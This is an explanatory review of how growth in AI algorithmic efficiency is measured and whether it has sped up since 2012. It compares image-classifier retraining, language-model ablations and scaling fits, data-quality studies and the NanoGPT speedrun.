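# Has algorithmic efficiency in AI grown faster in recent years? Growth rates compared across periods since 2012

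## What algorithmic efficiency is and how its growth is expressed

Algorithmic efficiency in machine learning measures how little computation a method needs to train a model to a given level of performance. It improves when researchers find better network designs, better training procedures or a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Most published measurements also include gains from better training data. Researchers usually state its growth as an annual factor. A factor of 2 means that the same result takes half as much computation a year later.

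Published estimates of the yearly growth factor have risen. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured a rate equivalent to about 1.7 a year for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a central estimate of 6 for language models, and in February 2026 its lead author, Anson Ho, gave 10 as his best guess in an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. Part of this apparent acceleration may be real, but the estimates come from different kinds of model, different tests and different statistical methods, and the range around the figure of 6 runs from 1 to 50. Whether growth has sped up matters because a break in the trend is one proposed sign that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*,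 want companies and third parties such as non-profit research organisations to track the rate of AI progress, among other things, with support from governments.

### Training compute and the compute-equivalent gain

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Like earlier work, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words in the training text). Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

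Counting operations excludes the effect of hardware from the measurement. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Cheaper chips and better algorithms both contributed to that fall, but only the contribution from algorithms counts as algorithmic efficiency.

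If an old method needs 100 units of training compute to reach some score and a new method needs 25, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old method needs four times as much compute to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate this gain by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. The gain is C′ divided by C, where C′ is the estimated compute the unimproved method would need to reach the improved model's higher score.

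If the gain is the same at every scale, a lab that uses all 100 units with the new method gets the model that the old method would have needed 400 units to produce. Those 400 units are the lab's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency, which was 25-fold by their measure.

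The awkward quantity in all this is C′. Often nobody has trained the old method at the scale required, and researchers have to estimate the result from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts performance from the resources spent. For language models the usual measure of performance is the loss, a penalty for predicting the next token badly, so lower is better. The law that Ho and colleagues took as their starting point in 2024 is

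L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of either removes, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher fits to data. Loss above the floor falls as a power of each resource. If α were 0.3, for instance, doubling the number of parameters would shrink the parameter term by about a fifth. Algorithmic progress enters the formula as a fiction: the researcher treats a newer model as though it had more parameters and more data than it really has, and asks how quickly this bonus has to grow from year to year to fit the published results. A bonus on the data side could come from an algorithm that learns more from each token or from text that is more worth learning from. The 2024 paper cannot tell the two apart. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason, and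 leans towards better data as the source of most of the gain.

Estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Pre-training is the long main stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training. Estimates based on the benchmark scores of finished models, such as the 2025 figure of 6, also include some of the gains from post-training, but developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to account for it properly. Part of the difference between early and late estimates may therefore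 come from what the researchers counted.

### Halving times and annual factors

Many papers give a halving time instead of an annual factor. This is the time in which the training compute needed for fixed performance falls by half. It is the same number as the doubling time of effective compute due to algorithms, and both names are in use. With the halving time T in months,

annual factor = 2^(12/T).

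Hernandez and Brown report that efficiency doubled every 16 months, which is growth of 2^0.75, or 1.68 times a year. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a doubling time of nine months, or 2.5 times a year. The 2024 language-model study's doubling time of about eight months gives 2.8 times a year, which later writers tend to round to 3. To convert a total over several years to an annual factor, take the root for that number of years. A 44-fold fall in compute over seven years gives the seventh root of 44, again about 1.7 times a year.

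| Halving time | Annual factor | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68 | 13 |
| 14 months | 1.81 | 20 |
| 9 months | 2.52 | 102 |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 181 |
| 5 months | 5.28 | 4,096 |
| 4.6 months | 6 | about 7,800 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 100,000 |

Economists often express the same speed as a continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the annual factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, which is equivalent to an annual factor of 3. Growth of 63% a year is an annual factor of 1.63. Comparing figures from several papers requires checking which convention each one follows.

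Converting a halving time into an annual growth factor reverses the ends of its confidence interval and changes which side is longer. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if repeated many times with fresh data. For the halving time of eight months, Ho and colleagues give an interval of around 5 to 14 months. A halving time of five months means efficiency multiplies by 5.3 a year, and 14 months means it multiplies by 1.8, so the low end in months becomes the high end in annual factors. The central value of 2.8 is 1.0 above the slow end and about 2.5 below the fast end, so the interval extends further towards fast progress, whereas in months it extends further towards slow progress. Compounding widens the gap, so that after five years the slow end implies training has become 20 times more efficient and the fast end over 4,000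 times.

Much of this detail is lost when the estimate is cited elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, gives the rate as about 3 times a year with no interval. A later figure of 6 then looks like a doubling of the pace, although it is only a little above the range of 1.8 to 5.3 and is itself much more uncertain. A confidence interval also reflects only noise in the data, assuming that the statistical model is sound. Anson Ho warns in an essay that relaxing some of the model's assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

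### What "faster" can mean

In the simplest sense, faster growth means a change to a higher steady rate. The halving time shortens, say from eight months to five, and stays short. On a chart of effective compute with a logarithmic scale, the trend line becomes steeper at some date and keeps its new slope. A forecaster who believed this had happened would be right to extrapolate the new slope.

A one-off jump can temporarily raise the measured growth rate even if the ordinary pace of improvement hasn't changed. Suppose efficiency triples every year, and in the fifth year a single invention adds a further factor of ten. Measured over years one to three, efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year. Over years four to six, it grows by a factor of 270 in total, or about 6.5 a year. Once the measurement window no longer includes the jump, the rate returns to 3. Language models have at least two candidates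 for such a jump: the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which most later language models are based, and the reasoning model. In an August 2025 newsletter on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Arden Berg rated the reasoning model as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks.

Efficiency can also seem to grow faster because labs train at a larger scale. The invented example above assumed that the new method gives a gain of 4 at any scale. Suppose instead that the gain is 4 at 100 units of compute, 8 at 1,000 and 16 at 10,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow for this by writing the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, where earlier work had used a single multiplier. They cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that pace, the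 gain in the example would rise by a factor of 1.5 every year without any new inventions, and by a factor of 2 if compute budgets began to grow tenfold a year. Faster growth in these budgets would therefore look like faster algorithmic progress in the data. This effect depends on measuring the gain against the old method, since the gain would stay constant if measured against the new one.

Future efficiency growth depends on which of these cases applies. A steeper steady rate may continue, a jump will not recur at regular intervals, and a gain that depends on scale stops growing when training runs stop getting larger.

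### Matching an old result and reaching a new one

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also raise the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute, which is called the performance effect. On a chart of performance against training compute, a better algorithm shifts the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

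All the annual factors in the table are horizontal distances, which measure how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. Much of the recent evidence is vertical, consisting of the scores of the best models at the time. To convert these scores into an annual factor, a researcher has to know how steeply performance rises with compute and remove the part of the improvement that came from bigger training runs. A faster rise in the best scores therefore doesn't prove that algorithmic efficiency is growing faster, because labs may just have spent more on training.

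The choice between the two methods also biases the result. Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet itself had reached an accuracy that no earlier system had. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to the same level might have taken an enormous amount of compute, but nobody ran that experiment, so the 44-fold total excludes any saving from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown concluded that their figure might strongly underestimate progress over the period, and that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterward. If so, a method that follows the frontier could give a higher annual factor than one that follows an old benchmark, even for the same algorithms and years.

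### The periods under comparison

Claims about acceleration mostly compare three periods. The first, before 2020, covers image classifiers from AlexNet onwards and early neural language models up to the first large Transformers. In the second, from 2020 to 2023, developers scaled up the pre-training of large language models and changed how they divided compute between parameters and data. The third, the reasoning-model period, began in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1. In the data Ho and colleagues assembled for their 2025 paper, every model that advanced the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

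Few published estimates fall within just one of these periods. The 2024 language-model study uses models from 2012 to 2023, so its rate is an average over the first two periods. Its range includes all of 2012–2019, the period covered by the image-classifier estimate, so comparing the two rates doesn't compare separate periods. Most of 2024 falls between the second and third periods. If a speed-up began then, before the first reasoning models, those models could not have started it.

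## Experiments that retrain old and new models

The most direct way to measure a compute-equivalent gain is to train models with the old and new methods and count the operations each needs to reach the same score. Researchers who do this don't have to guess at unpublished training details, and they can use the same test for both models. Few teams have tried it, and they have used only small models because the experiments are expensive. Their results cover image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and language models from 2012 to 2025. A public speed-training contest adds results from 2024 to 2026.

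### Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 image classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million labelled training images. For most of them, they took open-source code, kept the recommended settings with few changes, and noted when each model first matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's five best guesses. They calculated training compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in an epoch (one pass through the dataset) and by the number of epochs needed to reach that accuracy.

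EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 4 epochs to reach the accuracy AlexNet reached in 90, and each epoch took half as much compute. Together these savings account for the 44-fold fall in compute over seven years, a halving every 16 months. Both runs are tiny by later standards. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of records, gives figures equivalent to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet and 6 × 10¹⁵ for EfficientNet.

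Many newer designs did not improve on the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 needed more than AlexNet did, and ResNet-50 itself needed almost twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. Their designers aimed for higher final accuracy. Six models, including AlexNet, held the record for least compute at some point. The rates below use compute figures from Hernandez and Brown and publication dates from OpenAI.

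| Record model | Published | Total fall in compute | Fall since previous record | Annual factor for the step | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | | | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 1.9 | 19 | 2.8 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 46 months |
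| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 13 months |

Because the steps are so uneven, a comparison of periods depends heavily on where one period ends and the next begins. Splitting the vision records up to 2019 at MobileNet, in April 2017, gives efficiency growth by a factor of 1.6 a year before and 1.9 after, so growth appears to speed up. Splitting them at ShuffleNet, eleven weeks later, gives 1.8 before and 1.5 after, so growth appears to slow down. Six records over seven years are too few to settle whether growth changed by this much, and several later claims of acceleration rest on shorter periods.

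Hernandez and Brown published no confidence interval for the 44-fold total or the halving time, but some of their checks give a sense of the error. For the newer models, they smoothed the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) during training. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the models' final accuracy. They also found that AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its creators had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold.

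Because the period is long, such errors have little effect on the annual rate. A 30-fold total gain would still mean a factor of 1.6 a year, and if the true total were only a quarter of 44, the annual factor would fall only to 1.4. Over two years, the same fourfold error would halve the annual factor.

### Other targets and other tasks

The result could have been peculiar to AlexNet's rather low accuracy, so Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet reached that level with a tenth of the compute ResNet-50 needed, which they convert to a halving time of 17 months. This supports the AlexNet result, but it rests on a single pair of models. In OpenAI's table, the row for that pair gives a tenfold reduction, but the compute figures listed there differ by a factor of about 23.

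Training efficiency improved much faster in translation. The best-known neural translation system in 2014 was Seq2Seq, a recurrent network that took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. In 2017, the smaller of the two original transformers matched Seq2Seq's English-to-French score after about 20% of its 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP training run. That is a 61-fold gain in three years, or 3.9 times a year. The larger transformer was nine times as efficient as GNMT, a stronger recurrent system released one year earlier, in 2016.

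By the mid-2010s, efficiency in translation was already improving at a rate close to those later published for large language models. Over roughly the same years, from GoogLeNet to MobileNet, the image-classifier record improved by a factor of 1.4 a year. Comparing vision before 2020 with language after 2020 would therefore mistake an existing difference between the two fields for a change over time. The translation figure is itself limited because it includes a one-off jump, the change from recurrent networks to the transformer.

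Hernandez and Brown also report an eightfold efficiency gain in Go within about a year and a fivefold gain in the video game Dota 2 within two months. In each case, one research group reworked its own recent system. Hernandez and Brown treat these rates as different in kind from the progress of a whole field.

### Swapping out the parts of a language model

Nobody has repeated the AlexNet exercise for language models by training a long series of historical designs to one fixed target. Gundlach and colleagues instead ran an ablation study on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

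Most components had little effect on efficiency. Moving the normalisation step, which rescales the values inside the network, from after each block to before it improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, now the standard rule for updating parameters, improved it by a factor of 1.67. Rotary encodings, a newer way to represent word order, gave a factor of 1.44, and the SwiGLU activation function gave 1.17. The learning-rate schedules tested differed by less than 5%.

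If these gains were independent, their product would give the total. The product is 21.7 when it includes the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent design that was previously standard in language modelling. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the complete LSTM, the gain was 7.9. For the changes made to the transformer since 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicted 3.55, but testing the changes together gave 1.33. The researchers suggest that the parts of a network suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern design does more harm than going back to the old design altogether. The exact sizes are uncertain, because reading the gains from individual training curves instead of fitted trends changes 7.9 to 5.9 and 1.33 to 2.7. Either way, multiplying the gains claimed in a period's papers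 will overestimate its progress, and the excess probably grows with the number of papers.

Gundlach and colleagues then included efficiency gains from the literature for improvements they could not test well at this size: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3 for better data. These bring the total gain to a factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues' statistical estimate for 2012 to 2023 is 22,000, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for at this scale.

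### The steeper slope of the transformer

To find the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They used one collection of web text for both and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With C for training compute in FLOP and a loss floor of 1.9, the best results followed

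L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer,

L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

The larger exponent means that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two expressions equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's rises with the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.4. Within the range of the fits, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

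The improvements to the transformer since 2017 showed no such growth. A transformer with its main components reverted to their early forms had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

The gain from a second change, a different balance between parameters and training data, also depends on scale, but for another reason. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and advised developers to use most of any additional compute for more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in their 2022 Chinchilla paper that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from this change without running an experiment. They assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct, used it to calculate the loss a developer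 would get by following the Kaplan advice with a given amount of compute, and then calculated how much less compute the Chinchilla split would need for the same loss. The estimated gain is about 1.8-fold at 10²¹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan advice and then switched to the Chinchilla split, but for many models nobody outside the lab knows which approach the developer used.

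Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training budget of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that moving from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers raised efficiency by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and the changes that do not depend on scale by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measure each one's share by its logarithm. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, including 72% from the LSTM-to-transformer step.

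Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. They suggest the gap could come from better data, better tokenization, many small innovations or an error in their exponents.

### How far the extrapolation can carry

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 compute budget is about 65,000 times larger. The fits are tight within the measured range, but the slope could still change somewhere in the next five orders of magnitude.

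Even without a bend, a small error in the exponents grows over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. A cruder variation, which also shifts the predicted losses inside the measured range, gave 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, or 1.3 to 3.8 times a year. The researchers chose the scenarios behind these ranges, so the ranges are not confidence intervals.

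The LSTM baseline is the part I would expect critics to attack, were the matter argued at length: 

researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that a thorough search for better settings at every size might narrow the gap or even change its slope. They did test some of their choices. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than the one-layer version at every size, and removing dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, improved the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Earlier research on whether architecture can change the slope is divided. They cite a study of speech data in which transformers also scaled more steeply than LSTMs, and several others in which the choice of architecture or optimizer made little difference.

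An earlier version of the study, as Epoch AI described it in February 2026, gave a larger extrapolated gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, or 2.23 times a year. Part of the difference comes from the compute budget, which was almost eight times the one in the latest revision. The annual rate barely changed between versions, so it is more robust than the total.

### Growth without invention

The extrapolation estimates how much efficiency grows when training runs get larger and nothing new is invented. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave about a 77-fold gain over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. By 2023, the combined gain from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction was about 1,300-fold. The gain grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, mostly because training runs got larger.

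Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain of modern transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year with training compute rising 4.1-fold a year. The fitted exponents imply that the gain would grow by about 30% a year if compute doubled each year, and 2.4-fold a year if compute grew tenfold each year.

Labs that train only small models see much less progress. By the same reconstruction, everything discovered between 2012 and 2023 may add up to only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about 1.3 times a year. This figure is fairer to compare with the 1.7 times a year for image classifiers, because the AlexNet experiments were also small, using between about 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP. On that comparison, language models improved more slowly than vision models had. The tasks differ too much to call this a slowdown, but the retraining evidence no longer seems to show a faster rate for language.

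Correct measurements of the same models can differ even more when they use different reference methods. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by the 63% a year already mentioned. Efficiency relative to dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, doesn't grow at all, because each model in the series has the same twofold advantage over them.

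The choice of reference model affects any claim that efficiency growth has changed since 2012. A study that compares 2025 models with 2023 models leaves out gains that would appear against an LSTM, while a study that uses a reference from 2012 includes them. Using a distant reference for the earlier period and a recent one for the later period could hide a real acceleration. The reverse could show an acceleration that didn't happen.

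Epoch AI questions whether scale dependence is the main explanation for recent progress. In the year before its February 2026 essay, capabilities improved although training compute had not grown much. Gains that need larger training runs cannot easily explain that improvement, and Anson Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### Better data

Every classifier in the AlexNet comparison was trained on the same images, so the rate of 1.7× a year excludes gains from better data, which most estimates for language models include. A few experiments roughly indicate the size of those gains.

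In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues fixed the model design and training recipe and varied only the training text. They assembled 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran 416 baseline experiments on ways to select from it. The most effective step was to train a simple classifier to score documents for quality and keep only the best ones. For models with seven billion parameters trained with the same amount of compute, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filter.

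Their final model scored 64% on the test. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% and took 6.6 times as much compute to train. This comparison is less controlled than the filtering experiments because the models came from different developers and differed in more than their data.

A data filter that works on small models might fail on large ones, so Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several model sizes. Results at seven billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at about 400 million and 0.98 with results at about three billion. Better datasets therefore tended to stay better as the models grew, but this does not prove that the saving in compute stays the same size.

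Gundlach and colleagues put most of the older web datasets in this study within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the new one has a claimed tenfold gain. If both figures are right, much of the improvement in public training data came around 2024. This is one of the few hints of acceleration in the retraining evidence, and it is based on one dataset.

Patel and Han varied both the data and the model in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, starting with GPT-2 and OpenWebText and ending with OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipe and dataset with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

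At the largest budget, six years of better data increased efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes over the same period increased it by a factor of 3.7. The annual factors are 1.51 for data (one-standard-deviation interval 1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24 for models (1.19 to 1.29). Switching from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025 in one step gave an annual factor of 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65).

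Patel and Han describe the two sources of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, as in the ablations. The separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, whereas the combined gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

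In this experiment, the rate of 1.24 for model recipes is the most comparable to the AlexNet rate of 1.7, because both exclude better data. Even the joint rate of 1.57 is below the AlexNet rate. Neither rate supports the idea that progress at a fixed small scale was faster in 2019–2025 than in 2012–2019.

There are good reasons to expect higher rates at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that many model improvements help only in large models or with long texts, and that others made large training runs possible without reducing the compute needed for a small one. Better data, however, could help large models less, since they have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers and much computer code, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText on tests made up mostly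 of everyday English. Such reversals between neighbouring years make the series too noisy to show whether the pace changed between 2019 and 2025.

These experiments left out synthetic data, which makes training compute harder to count. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, or train a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. If developers rely on such methods more than they did before 2020, uncounted compute will inflate later estimates of efficiency growth more than earlier ones.

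### The GPT-2 speed-training contest

The closest equivalent to the AlexNet series for the years since 2024 is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each run must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The programmer Andrej Karpathy set that target with his reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

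Karpathy's version took the equivalent of 45 minutes in early 2024. By January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut the time to 3 minutes. It stayed there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. In May 2026, djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* reported a record of 81.2 seconds.

Over the two years, training time fell 33-fold, or almost sixfold a year. Nearly all of the reduction came at the start, when the time fell 15-fold in well under a year. From January 2025 to May 2026 it fell 2.2-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year, close to the old AlexNet rate. A new contest starts from a baseline that nobody has tried hard to optimise, and contestants can begin with methods already known elsewhere. For example, rotary encodings were added early but had been in use well before 2024. The early gains therefore show how quickly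 people applied existing knowledge, and the later rate is a better guide to new discoveries.

Even the later rate is an imperfect measure of algorithmic efficiency, because the contest is scored by time rather than by operations. Contestants can save time by using lower-precision arithmetic and keeping the chips busier, without reducing the number of operations. Such savings can be large. Hernandez and Brown noted that contestants in DAWNBench, an earlier contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold in less than a year, while the compute needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold over four years. Part of the speedrun's progress does come from learning more per token. By September 2024, the contest's code repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), needed 5 billion tokens, down from the 10 billion that Karpathy's code had needed.

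In the essay *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a member of the Gundlach team praises the contest's thorough records but warns that it misses every gain that depends on scale and that contestants tune their entries to the benchmark. A steady rate of improvement in the speedrun therefore doesn't rule out faster progress in large models.

AI agents have also begun to work on training efficiency in the contest. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent records credited to AI agents as of April. In May Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two weeks in which coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a separate track, where the aim is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the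 human record of 2,990.

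## Statistical fits to published models, 2012 to 2023

To avoid the cost of retraining models, researchers can collect published ones, record each one's date, size, amount of training data and test score, and fit a formula that predicts the score from the other three. If newer models score better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the formula's date term measures that improvement, and researchers can convert it to a halving time. The largest dataset of this kind for language models spans more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute, far more than anyone has covered by retraining.

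The approach's weakness is that nobody controlled how these models differ. Developers tended to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so later models are usually also bigger. Separating the effect of better methods from the effect of scale therefore depends on the exceptions in the record.

### Image classifiers up to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu assembled 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, taking at most three models from any paper and leaving out re-implementations of older designs. Pilz and colleagues note that the data run to 2022, three years beyond the retraining study by Hernandez and Brown. Few papers state their total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu calculated it from the network's structure and the number of images processed, or from the training time and the speed of the chips.

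Their measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess is right. They treat it as the product of two fractions:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the fractions multiply, a model that is short of data scores badly however much compute it has. Each quantity grows with the resource itself and with the date:

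C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

The halving time follows from the first of these lines. A doubling of compute adds α_compute × ln 2 to C, and a year of better algorithms adds α_year. Algorithms therefore contribute as much as one doubling of compute in

T = ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years.

The fitted values are 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which gives a halving time of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu used the bootstrap, drawing new datasets at random from their own, with repeats, and fitting the formula again to each. The mean halving time over these refits was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. The mean corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.5 times per year, and the interval to gains of 1.4 to 10.4 times per year.

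Retraining had given a doubling time of 16 months, or growth of 1.7 times a year, for the same task over largely the same years. Erdil points out in *Algorithmic progress*, a summary for Epoch AI, that the two results are statistically consistent, since 16 months lies well inside the wide interval around the faster estimate. But if someone used the slower figure for one period and the faster figure for another, growth would appear to become half as fast again, largely because the method had changed.

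Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons for the difference. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which old designs can also reach with a little more compute, so measuring at that level makes progress look slow. Their appendix gives this explanation only modest support. The halving time there is 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, and 6.7 months for a target of 80%. It falls sharply only at the very top, to 0.67 months for 88%. At AlexNet's level, their approach still gives about twice as many doublings per year as Hernandez and Brown measured.

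The other reason is that old models retrained today benefit from modern software libraries that run faster on the same chip. This probably explains little, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations rather than time.

If efficiency grew 1.7 times a year until 2019, the extra three years could account for the gap only if it then grew about 6.6 times a year from 2019 to 2022, bringing the decade's average up to 2.5. Erdil and Besiroglu's data cannot confirm or exclude such a burst. They assumed a constant rate because the dataset was too small, and too concentrated in its later years, to support a separate value for each year, and they warn readers not to take the assumption as a finding. The dataset was also too small to fit reliably without added constraints that pull the coefficients towards zero. Without them, about 5% of the refits produced unrealistic values for the effect of data.

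No estimate for vision appears to use data after 2022. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still takes its vision figure from Erdil and Besiroglu. Vision research therefore offers no evidence on whether efficiency growth changed in the years when the highest estimates for language models appeared.

### The augmented scaling law

Ho and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024. They collected more than 400 models from around 200 papers and tested about 25 more themselves. About 231 models had all the information they needed. They dropped roughly 50 of these so that no paper contributed more than three models to the main fit. The scores come from three standard text collections: two versions of WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Papers report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power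 of the loss, so it converts directly into the loss that scaling laws predict.

This estimate excludes compressed models, models that look up text while answering, and models distilled from a larger "teacher" model. A teacher model's uncounted compute therefore shouldn't inflate the estimate.

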